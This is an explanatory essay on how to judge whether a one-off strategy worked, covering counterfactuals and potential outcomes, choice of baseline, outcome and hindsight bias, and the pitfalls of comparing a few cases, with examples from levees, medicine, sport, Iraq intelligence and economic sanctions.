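# Judging whether a strategy worked when events happen once and the alternative cannot be observed

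## What does it mean to say that a strategy worked?

A strategy is a course of action that a person, organisation or government follows, expecting it to bring about a certain outcome. Judging one is fairly easy when the same action is repeated many times under similar conditions. A factory, for example, can try two settings of a machine on alternate days and count the faulty parts. But many strategies, such as a country's embargo or a movement's campaign for a law, are carried out only once. To say what such a strategy achieved, an evaluator has to compare what happened with a course of events that never took place.

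Three strategies for influencing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) raise this problem. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China to hold back Chinese AI, especially its military uses. People worried about the dangers of AI have founded companies that build it, hoping that a leading developer whose purpose is safety will change how the whole industry behaves. Campaigners have used open letters, protests and lobbying to press governments and companies to be more cautious.

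In older debates, studies of the same strategy sometimes reached opposite verdicts. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) lists major cases of economic sanctions, from the League of Nations' measures against Italy in 1935 to those against Iraq and Serbia in the 1990s, and notes that some studies report success in the same cases where others report failure. Part of the difficulty is that scholars define "success" differently. Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, describes a debate on peacekeeping missions in which five scholars disagreed about what success means, whether costs and counterfactuals matter to it, and whether to judge a mission by its own goals or by higher values such as peace and justice.

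### Four claims that "it worked" can make

Imagine a town on a river that builds a levee before the flood season. In the autumn the mayor announces that the levee worked. She could mean any of these:

- The town carried out the plan: the levee stands where the engineers drew it.
- The town reached its aim: it stayed dry.
- The plan caused the town to reach its aim: without the levee, the streets would have flooded.
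- The world is better on balance than it would have been, once one counts the cost of the levee and everything else it did, including to the villages downstream.

If the town builds the levee and the river never rises that year, the levee isn't the reason the town stayed dry. The levee can also keep the town dry but divert water that ruins more property downstream than the levee saved. A plan can fail at its aim and still leave the world better off through a side effect. It is also useful to know whether the town carried out the plan, because a flood through a half-finished levee is poor evidence against levees.

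A strategy often has several aims, which makes it harder to say whether it worked. In the Gulf War of 1991, as Baldwin points out, the United States wanted to get Iraq out of Kuwait, restore the Kuwaiti government, keep Israel out of the fighting and discourage other aggressors. A government can achieve each aim in part, and it can also lose ground, as when an attempt to undermine a regime rallies the population behind it. Politicians also have reasons to restate their aims. When President Clinton threatened to attack Iraq in February 1998, the press described his stated goal as so modest that he could easily declare it achieved. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999/2000), holds that scholars should measure success against the goals policymakers really had, which requires finding out what those goals were.

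A strategy's public reputation is a poor guide to whether it worked. fp21's *Evaluating Policy Success and Failure in Foreign Policy* gives the example of the HIV epidemic, in which a scandal drove several French ministers to resign even though France had a limited number of infections. Spain had many avoidable infections, but there were few political consequences.

The claim about the balance is the hardest to establish, and it is usually the one that matters most. In Baldwin's comparison, a firm that sells a million widgets at a loss is less successful than a firm that sells two at a profit. Firms can use money as a common measure, but a government weighing lives, alliances and trade has no such unit and can only make rough judgements. Two people who agree on every consequence of a policy may therefore still disagree about its balance.

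### The outcome that nobody observes

The claim about causes and the claim about the balance both refer to something that did not happen. Statisticians have a compact notation for this. Let Y stand for whatever one cares about, such as the town's losses in the flood season. Y(1) is the value that Y takes if the town builds the levee, and Y(0) is the value it takes if the town does not, with everything before the decision the same. These are the two "potential outcomes", and the effect of the levee is their difference:

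Y(1) − Y(0)

Once the town builds the levee, people can observe Y(1) but never Y(0). Y(0) has become the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the town had not followed the strategy. If the town had voted the levee down, people could observe only Y(0). Nobody can observe both values for the same unit (a person, a town, a country), so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986) named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. His example is a nine- or ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. People can observe the child's test score at the end, but not the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard programme.

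With an outcome that is simply yes or no, such as whether the town stays dry, there are four possibilities.

| Dry with the levee? | Dry without it? | What the levee did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Kept the town dry |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing: the town would have stayed dry anyway |
| No | No | Nothing: the town would have flooded anyway |
| No | Yes | Caused the flood, for instance by trapping rainwater behind it |

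If the town builds the levee and stays dry, the levee either saved it or made no difference. If the town builds it and floods, the levee either made no difference or did harm. Either result rules out two of the four possibilities but doesn't show which of the other two is true. *Problem of causal inference* gives a similar example from medicine. A patient called Joyce receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new surgery, she would have died after one. Her doctors see that she lived four years, but they can't tell from her record that the surgery would have shortened her life by three.

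Not every statistician accepts that the problem is fundamental. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) calls it an artefact of the potential-outcomes approach, which the paper describes as needlessly complicated. The objection is useful to someone choosing what to do next. A doctor with a new patient needs to know how patients tend to fare under each treatment, and can learn that from different patients without assuming that each one has a pair of outcomes, one of which is never observed. The objection is less useful to someone looking back at a single strategy and asking what it changed, because that question is about one history and does depend on the unobserved outcome.

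### Compared with what?

"Without the levee" is still vague, because a town that rejects a levee does something else. The baseline is the specific alternative we compare a strategy with, and choosing a different one can reverse the verdict on whether the strategy worked. The net effect is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome under the baseline, including side effects.

The same levee in the same flood can count as a success or a failure, depending on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that the levee cost 10 million to build and kept the town dry, but sent water over farms downstream that lost 8 million, for a total cost of 18 million. Doing nothing would have led to 40 million in flood damage, so compared with that, the levee saved 22 million. But if the vote on the levee had failed, the council would have dredged the riverbed instead, which would have cost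 6 million and left 9 million in damage. Compared with that total of 15 million, the levee cost 3 million more. The town's best option was to move the lowest houses uphill for a total of 11 million, and the levee cost 7 million more than that.

Which of the three baselines to use depends on the purpose. Comparing the plan with doing nothing shows whether it beat inaction, though inaction is often not what would have followed. Comparing it with the likely replacement comes closest to measuring what the levee's supporters changed by winning the vote. Comparing it with the best available plan tests the choice itself, and a strategy can at best match that baseline, since it was one of the available plans. This comparison judges how the choice turned out, not how wise it was given what the council knew at the time. Advocates tend to compare a policy with nothing and critics with an ideal, so a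 verdict is of little use unless its baseline is stated.

Arguments about foreign policy often depend on this point. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses the scholar Stephen Walt's claim that the United States would have been better off with "offshore balancing", a strategy of leaving regional powers to check one another and stepping in only when they cannot. This claim compares America's actual strategy with a specific alternative. The essay also raises the possibility of comparing America's record with that of other states, but those states started from different positions, and a country may outperform all of them even if it chose the worse of its two options.

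Even a numerical success rate needs a baseline. One well-known count puts the success rate of economic sanctions at 35%, and many writers call that low. Baldwin quotes the political scientist Marc Simon, who asks what it is low compared to. Estimates for countries that start wars run from 40% to 72%, but Baldwin distrusts even those, because the literature on war rarely defines victory and often leaves out its costs. Sanctions might still be the better choice in a given case, despite a lower chance of success, if they are cheap enough. A fair comparison also has to count the savings. Herbert Simon, the theorist of organisations, made it a rule to compare the expensive option's results with the cheap option's results plus whatever else the difference in cost would buy.

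### What levees do, and what this levee did

"Levees prevent floods" is a claim about what a type of action tends to do, while "this levee prevented this flood" is a claim about the cause of one event. Philosophers call the second kind a claim of token causation. The standard example in *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason* is that an assassin's poisoning the coffee caused the victim to die. Evidence for the general claim is relevant to the particular one but does not settle it, and statisticians have worked out how much it leaves uncertain.

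Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, consider how probable it is that a drug killed Ann, a woman who took it and died. Even the best possible experimental data can usually only put limits on that probability. To use invented figures, suppose that of 100 people like Ann, 30 die if all of them take the drug and 12 die if none do. At one extreme, the drug never saves anybody, so the 12 who would have died without it are among the 30 who die with it, and the drug accounts for 18 of the 30 deaths, or 60%. At the other extreme, the drug saves all of those 12 and kills 30 different people, so it accounts for every death among those who take it. An experiment would show 30 deaths with the drug and 12 without it in either case. The probability that the drug killed Ann is therefore somewhere between 60% and 100%, and a larger trial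 of the same kind would not narrow the range.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives the lower limit as 1 − 1/RR, or zero if that is negative, where RR is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. Here RR is 2.5, so the lower limit is 60%. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities requires a probability above 50%, which an RR above 2 guarantees. If RR is below 2, the probability may still exceed 50%, but the group data cannot show that it does.

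Ann's case is also favourable because researchers can study other people like her. For an embargo or a campaign, there may be no group from which to estimate the two risks.

### When the result would have come anyway

Now suppose that 90 of the 100 die with the drug and 70 without it. At most 30 of those 90 would have lived without the drug, so the chance that it caused any one of those deaths is at most a third. Similarly, if a result was likely anyway, a strategy that seems to have produced it probably changed little.

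The extreme version is overdetermination, where the result would have come about another way. If two assassins each put a fatal dose in the coffee, to use that example again, the victim would still have died if either one had not acted. Suppose instead that the second assassin only watches, ready to poison the coffee if the first loses his nerve. The victim would still have died without the first assassin, but only the first poisoned him. Philosophers call this second case preemption. The natural test of whether something caused the death is whether the death would have happened without it. By that test, the first assassin did not cause the death in either case, though he plainly committed murder. Preemption has been a lasting difficulty for theories that define causes by such tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts that David Lewis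 proposed a fairly radical revision of his own theory, the best known of these, because of doubts about how it handled preemption.

When judging a strategy, we should separate whether it produced an outcome from whether it made a difference to that outcome. A campaign's members may have written a law and won the votes for it, yet made no difference to whether it passed, because a rival group would have got it through the same year. In the notation above, both Y(1) and Y(0) are "the law passes", so the effect is zero. Holland describes such a case as a cause with a null effect. Someone assigning credit may care who did the work, but someone deciding where to send the next donation should care whether the campaign changed the outcome.

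A strategy can have a real effect without changing whether something happens. If the rival group would otherwise have won the law three years later or in a weaker form, the campaign brought the law forward or strengthened it. Anyone who records only whether a law passed will miss this. If a strategy aims only to delay something, the outcome to measure is when it happens.

The effects of several strategies also do not add up to the total change. If two campaigns could each have won a law alone, neither made a difference individually, because the law would have passed with only the other, but it would not have passed if both had been absent. If the law needed both campaigns, each can truthfully claim that it would not have passed without them, and a funder who adds up their claims will count the same law twice.

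### Why a trial works for many towns and not for one history

Randomised trials deal with the missing outcome by estimating an average effect across many cases instead of the effect in a single case. For example, a coin toss could decide whether each of 200 similar towns builds a levee, so that about half do. Because only the coin decides, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how badly they would have flooded without a levee. The average loss in the towns without levees can then stand in for the average Y(0) of the towns with levees, which cannot be observed. Subtracting the average loss without levees from the average loss with them estimates the average effect, which Holland writes as the expected value of Y(1) minus the expected value of Y(0). If the towns choose for themselves, this difference can mislead, since those that expect the worst floods may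 be the ones that build. This is confounding, where a third factor influences both the choice and the outcome.

Holland says that the method needs a population that is "large" in some sense, not one or two units. Tossing a coin to decide whether a single town builds a levee removes any suspicion about why the town built it, but still leaves only one outcome and no second group to supply the other average.

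A good trial elsewhere may not help much either, because the average effect can hide wide variation. Holland warns that if we are interested in one particular unit, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". For example, results from 200 towns on clay are of little use to a town on sandy ground, where water seeps under the levee.

The units may also affect one another. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that each unit's outcome can in principle depend on the treatment of every other unit, so with N units, each has 2^N potential outcomes. If ten towns along a river can each have a levee or not, there are 1,024 combinations, and the flooding in any one town may differ in each. States and companies that watch their rivals and respond are closer to this case than to that of patients treated separately.

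Holland also describes a way of learning about a single unit without a large population, which people use every day. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch turned it on. They assume that the lamp would have stayed off had they left the switch alone, and that flicking the switch back and forth does not change the lamp. Both assumptions are plausible for a lamp. But when a government lifts an embargo after five years, the target country has found other suppliers and built its own factories, and conditions elsewhere have changed too. The embargo's Y(0) then has to come from some [other method of estimating the counterfactual](#), each with its own assumptions that nobody can check against what would have happened without the embargo.

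## How much does a good or bad result say about the decision?

The quality of a decision depends on what the deciders knew, or could have found out, at the time. Rating it by how it turned out instead is called outcome bias. Even if the town could learn what the flood season would have brought without the levee, it would know only whether the levee had saved it money, not whether the council had decided well. A council that studies every option can still meet a flood that its engineers put at one in five hundred, and one that ignores its engineers can be lucky with the weather.

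### One operation with two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of 15 medical decisions. In the first account, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds. Another account is identical except that the operation fails and the man dies. In other pairs, the disease is different or the patient makes the choice himself.

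Baron and Hershey asked the students to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision to operate on the heart averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, successes scored an average of 0.70 points higher than failures. Students rated the success higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which may have narrowed the gap.

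Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successes higher on average. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher.

Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew more than the account mentioned, and took a death as evidence that he had missed a warning sign. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody has inside knowledge. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that choice at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. The students still showed outcome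 bias when they knew the counterfactual, because their ratings also depended on how the option he turned down would have come out.

In their last experiment, students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, where each would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In some versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few reds, but not after a red one. The classmate who lost both draws had therefore reasoned better than the one who won both. Yet when she won both, 13 students became more willing to let her choose for them and one became less willing. When she lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

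Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, preregistering their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each participant read only one version, which is closer to real life, where someone judging a decision sees only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The effect size (Cohen's d, the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings) was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The original effect sizes for this case were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the two sets hard to compare.

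Most of these participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought the ending should count. Only 44 said it definitely or probably should not, and even they rated successes 0.75 points higher than failures. The majority may have been applying a principle they believe in, but that principle is hard to defend here because the account already gave the odds and the ending added nothing about what the physician knew. Neither study included a group that read no ending, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

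### Remembering the odds after the event

Baron and Hershey's students were told the odds, but real decisions rarely come with agreed odds. An evaluator has to estimate how likely failure looked beforehand, and knowing the outcome can distort that estimate too. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reports experiments, first published in 1975, in which students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. One passage was about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, but each group was given a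 different ending, so three of the four were told something false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the events in the passage.

In Fischhoff's research, students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed it had. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who had read an ending rated it more probable than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats mattered more to students who read of a British victory than to those who read of a Gurkha victory.

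Fischhoff points out that some of this may be reasonable. Someone who learns that the British won may have learned something about colonial wars, and nobody can calculate the true probability of a war that happened once. His second experiment is better evidence of a mistake. Students tried to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they overestimated what they would have known without it.

Attempts to replicate that experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect size of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed replication also examined symptoms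 of depression, and its result is described in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent.

Christensen-Szalanski (1991) reviewed the wider literature on hindsight bias and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. The review estimated that the bias might change nobody's decision in some settings and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others. More recently, Blank and colleagues (2026), quoted by Rubin, expected preregistration to protect researchers from the bias but found no sign that it did. They concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. An evaluator should watch for hindsight bias, but outcome bias has firmer experimental support.

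### Luck on the court and on the pitch

Students reading about invented patients have nothing at stake. Researchers can also test people who do by studying professional sport, where results sometimes depend on a few centimetres or a single point.

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) used data from more than 20,000 games in the American professional league to study how basketball coaches change their strategy between games. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so a narrow loss is hardly a reason to change strategy. But coaches were more likely to change it after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when they had been expected to lose, and even when the causes were outside the team's control. According to BYU News, the economists estimated that these hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team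 each season.

Coaches may also change the line-up after a defeat because their employers judge them by results too, and a change at least makes them appear to be responding. In that case the bias may lie partly with the owners, though the team is still worse off.

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, isolated luck more directly. They compared more than 13,000 football shots that hit the frame of the goal, matching those that went in with those that stayed out from similar places on the pitch. Chance largely decides which way the ball bounces, so the shots that stayed out can show how the scorers would have been treated if they had missed. The University of Technology Sydney (2019), Page's university, reports that the two groups of players did not differ significantly in average performance. But the scorers got significantly more playing time in the next match,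 and journalists and fans rated them higher. The lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result and when the player was not yet established. Scoring might give a player confidence, which could be a reason to play him more in the next match, but it wouldn't justify a higher rating for the match he had just played.

### What one result is worth

A result carries some information about whether a decision was sound. Suppose that sound plans succeed 60% of the time and unsound plans 40% of the time, and that an evaluator initially thinks a plan is equally likely to be either. Out of 200 such plans, the 100 sound ones produce 60 successes and the 100 unsound ones produce 40. Since 60 of the 100 successes come from sound plans, one success raises the evaluator's probability that the plan was sound from 50% to 60%. One failure would lower it to 40%.

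Now suppose the same planner makes a series of separate plans, either all sound or all unsound. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of "sound" by 60/40, or 1.5. After seven successes in a row, the odds are about 17 to 1, a probability of 94.5%. An eighth brings them to about 26 to 1, or 96%, so it takes eight in a row to pass 95%. Even a planner whose plans are all sound has less than a 2% chance of starting with eight successes.

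Each failure cancels one success, so a mixed record needs eight more successes than failures. A planner who succeeds 60% of the time would, on average, have that lead only after 40 decisions (24 successes and 16 failures), but a government that imposes one embargo has only one result.

Rates of 60% and 40% are close together, and other pairs give very different answers. The evaluator in each row below again starts at 50%.

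| Sound plans succeed | Unsound plans succeed | Chance the plan was sound, after a success | Chance the plan was sound, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

If the rates are far apart, as in the second row, a single result is strong evidence. The third row resembles routine aircraft maintenance. Good work almost never ends in a crash, so a crash is strong evidence of bad work, but a safe landing proves little. The fourth row describes a long shot, such as a small group's campaign for an international treaty. Most such campaigns fail however well their organisers plan them, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing about the planning from a failure.

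Election forecasts are a real example of this. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016*, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning, and other estimates went as high as 99%. Silver had therefore given her defeat a chance of nearly 29%, while the most confident forecast had given it 1%. Someone who had trusted these two forecasts equally should afterwards have favoured Silver's by about 29 to 1. But the defeat was poor evidence that Silver had done bad work, since events with a 29% chance happen often.

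The calculation needs two success rates, and nobody has measured either for a one-off strategy. An evaluator can still estimate roughly how often a competent planner would have failed in the same position. If a competent planner would have failed quite often, the failure should not change her opinion of the planner much.

A result can also be informative if it exposes a fact that the decision-makers could have known. Suppose the levee collapses and investigators find that it stood on sand, which a cheap test drilling would have revealed. The council's failure to test is good evidence that it decided badly. It would have been equally good evidence if the levee had held, but probably nobody would have looked. Baron and Hershey note that a complaint about not gathering enough information is just as valid after a good result, though a bad one brings it to mind, and that governments seldom set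 up inquiries into policies that turned out well.

### The missing weapons in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. Many people concluded that the analysts had been incompetent or had given in to political pressure.

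The political scientist Robert Jervis argued against that inference in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He thought the agencies had reached the most plausible conclusion given what they knew. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden programmes from inspectors in the 1990s. He kept obstructing inspections even though this prolonged the sanctions on Iraq, which made little sense for a ruler with nothing to hide. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held similar beliefs.

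Jervis did find serious faults in the analysts' work. They were much more certain than their evidence allowed, and they didn't make clear how much they relied on what seemed plausible for Saddam rather than on direct evidence. But he thought better work would mainly have lowered their confidence and would probably not have reversed their conclusion.

The election arithmetic also applies here. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful analysts would have put the chance that Iraq had the weapons at 75%, and the actual analysts put it at 98%. Careful analysts who concluded "yes" would be wrong in one such case out of four, so the error alone is weak evidence against someone who leaned towards "yes". It is much stronger evidence against someone who gave "no" only a 2% chance. An inquiry that treats the wrong conclusion as proof of a bad process will look for a blunder large enough to explain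 it, and may pay too little attention to the overconfidence.

In defending the analysts, Jervis had to reconstruct afterwards what a reasonable analyst would have believed, and other scholars may reconstruct it differently. His defence also covers only the analysts' judgement about weapons. Whether invading was a wise response to that judgement is a separate question, because the decision to invade had its own options and odds.

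### The case for judging by results

Voters, boards and courts often judge by results, for some good reasons. Outsiders rarely see how an organisation reached a decision, and the people who made it have an interest in describing it flatteringly. Baron and Hershey accept that the result is then fair evidence about what the decision makers knew. If we know only that a decision led to a space-shuttle accident, they think it reasonable to start by assuming the decision was bad. Punishing people more severely for worse results may also set a clearer precedent, because a court usually can't establish what someone knew. Judging by results also helps hold leaders accountable, because otherwise they could always reply that the plan was sound but unlucky.

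People can also learn from results. Someone who draws several red cards from an unknown deck has learned something about the deck and should use that next time.

The reasons for judging a decision by its result weaken as the evaluator learns more about the decision. If she can see the options, evidence and odds the decision-makers had, the result adds little to her view of their reasoning. As Baron and Hershey note, learning from results also requires a sequence of similar decisions. People may still learn something about the world from a one-off strategy without concluding that the decision-makers should have known it already.

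Judging by results can also distort what people attempt. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high than when they are low. They suggest that people anticipate how they will feel about their decision once they know the outcome. Raising the chance of preventing a disaster from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 90%, but a leader who expects to regret any effort that ends in failure has little reason to attempt the first.

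Results are a reasonable standard for judging someone who makes many similar decisions and can hide the reasons for them, such as a fund manager. For a strategy that a government or movement follows only once, the reasoning deserves more weight, if someone can inspect it. But decision-makers can also make their reasoning look more careful than it was, for instance by documenting options they never meant to consider.

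### What to record about a decision

To judge the reasoning, an evaluator needs to establish what the deciders knew, what else they could have found out with reasonable effort, and whether they tried. She should list the options they considered, why they rejected some, and any obvious ones they missed. She also needs the probability they gave to each important result, as a number if possible, because "high confidence" can mean 70% to one reader and 98% to another. The Iraq example shows how much that difference matters.

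Such a record would be short for Baron and Hershey's heart patient. He could expect ten more years, in pain, without the operation. The operation had an 8% chance of killing him at once and would otherwise give him about 15 more years, mostly free of pain. That averages 13.8 years (92% of 15), assuming the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation. A person who fears an early death more than he values the later years could reasonably refuse. The evaluator can judge either choice without knowing how the operation went.

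Ideally, an evaluator judges the decision before she looks at the result. Knowing the result can change how people remember the odds, so a record the deciders wrote beforehand is much better evidence than their recollections. If no such record exists, she can give the case to a colleague with the result removed, unless the case is famous. When the result is already known, it may still help to examine the reasoning before giving a verdict. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and others (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the deciders' intentions before asking them to evaluate the decision.

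Good results need the same scrutiny as bad ones. If the levee holds, someone should still find out whether the council tested the ground. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises its staff to ask people how they made their decisions, and to try different scenarios on those who rely on general rules, in case they keep a rule only because it once worked in another situation.

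## What goes wrong when a few past cases are compared?

An evaluator who cannot learn much from one embargo or one campaign may turn to earlier ones. To judge whether campaigns work, for example, they might check whether countries with a campaign passed a law and countries without one did not. But there may be only three or ten comparable cases, too few for statistical comparison to separate the possible causes. Researchers call this the small-n problem, where n is the number of cases. The cases are also rarely a fair sample, because researchers choose which ones to study, and governments and their opponents influence which ones occur.

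### Mill's methods

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out rules for finding causes by comparing cases in *A System of Logic* (1843). Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), reviews how political scientists have used them. Under the method of agreement, if several cases of an outcome have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or its effect. Under the method of difference, if a case with the outcome and a case without it differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Here are three invented countries:

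| Country | Campaign for the law | Recent scandal | Left-wing government | Law passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A and B both passed the law, and the campaign is the only other thing they have in common, so by the method of agreement the campaign is the cause. C had no campaign and did not pass the law but was otherwise the same as A, so the method of difference leads to the same conclusion.

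According to Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, a researcher who reasons this way from a few cases must assume that chance plays no part, so a cause always produces its effect; that every case has been recorded without error; that the outcome has only one cause; and that causes do not interact. Lieberson considered these assumptions unrealistic for most social processes.

The first assumption matters a great deal with two cases. Suppose campaigns make no difference and every country has a 50% chance of passing the law. In a pair like A and C, there is a 25% chance that only the country with the campaign passes it. If campaigns instead raise the chance of passing from 30% to 60%, the same pattern appears 42% of the time (60% × 70%). In the other 58% of pairs, a researcher using the method of difference would miss a real effect. Finding the pattern is therefore only about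 1.7 times as likely if campaigns have this effect as it is if they make no difference.

The other assumptions can fail just as easily. If a campaign works only after a scandal has angered voters, someone who compares two countries without scandals will find no law in either and conclude that campaigns achieve nothing. If a court orders the government of country D to pass the law, although nobody campaigned for it, then A, B and D do not all have a campaign in common. A researcher using the method of agreement would therefore rule out the campaign as a cause, even if it produced the laws in A and B. A historian who overlooked the campaign in B would make the same mistake.

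*The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (Kurzman, 2025) points out that Mill explicitly rejected these two methods for social science, where he preferred to test theories, much as astronomers do. He ridiculed people who ask how certain causes can have made one country prosper "when another has prospered without them". Few social scientists had heard of the methods in 1970, but both were standard within a decade.

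A researcher could drop Mill's strict rules and look for two very similar cases. She then uses C's actual result in place of A's Y(0), the potential-outcomes notation for what would have happened in A without the campaign. Seawright explains in *Beyond Mill* (2018) that this requires the two cases to have the same Y(0), or nearly the same, because with only one case on each side, differences between cases cannot cancel out as they do in a large randomised trial.

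Seawright gives the example of two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard. Koch was fairly open about his political views, while Menard avoided publicity. One explanation is that customers could boycott Menard's chain of home improvement stores, while Koch's companies sold mostly to other companies. But Koch also came from a successful business family and gave to museums in Manhattan, while Menard grew up in the middle class and stayed in Wisconsin. To conclude that the boycott risk explains the difference in their openness, one has to assume that all these other differences had small effects. A reader who thinks social circles matter just as much has no reason to accept that assumption. The problem is likely to be worse when comparing countries, since most pairs of countries are much less alike than these two men.

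### Studying only the successes

People who want to know what makes a strategy succeed often study a few famous successes. Researchers call this selecting on the outcome (or "on the dependent variable"). It can reveal what the successes have in common, but the failures may share the same traits.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the theory that repressing labour helps a developing economy to grow. Many scholars had drawn this conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly while their governments kept tight control over workers and unions. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or fully under government control, or very severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with each country's growth in income per person from 1960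 to 1982.

Among East Asian countries alone, the theory that repressing labour speeds growth seemed to hold. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth (r² = 0.56). In the wider set of developing countries, they accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones.

The East Asian result shows that a researcher can select on the outcome without meaning to. A specialist might study East Asia because she knows the region, but its economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region is nearly the same as choosing fast growth. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, because her scores were rough and a fuller analysis might have found an effect that her simple comparison missed.

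The choice of dates can have the same effect as the choice of countries. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested that Chile's inflation would come under control once competing groups had learned that pushing up wages and prices was futile. His figures ended in 1961, when inflation was 10%, after 33% in 1959 and 5% in 1960. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this. The policies of a conservative government, which briefly brought inflation down, explained the two good years better.

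### Counting sanctions

A researcher can avoid hand-picking cases by collecting every one she can find. For economic sanctions, the best-known attempt is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), whose third edition covers 174 cases. The success rate of about 35% that Baldwin discusses comes from this project. According to Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted 40 successes among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. Earlier writers had mostly studied famous embargoes, which were often famous because they had dragged on without success, so a full count made sanctions look more effective.

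The political scientist Robert Pape then reviewed the same 40 successes and accepted only five, which lowers the success rate from 35% to about 4%. In 18 of the others, he thought that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome. In eight, the target had never made the concession. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions at all. Elliott and Pape continued the argument in 1998, when Pape defended his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

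The largest group in Pape's recount is the 18 cases involving force. When war or a threat of war followed sanctions, deciding whether the sanctions deserve any credit requires judging what the target would have done without them. Counting 115 cases does not remove this problem, because whoever labels a case a success has already made that judgement, and any statistical analysis of the labels depends on it.

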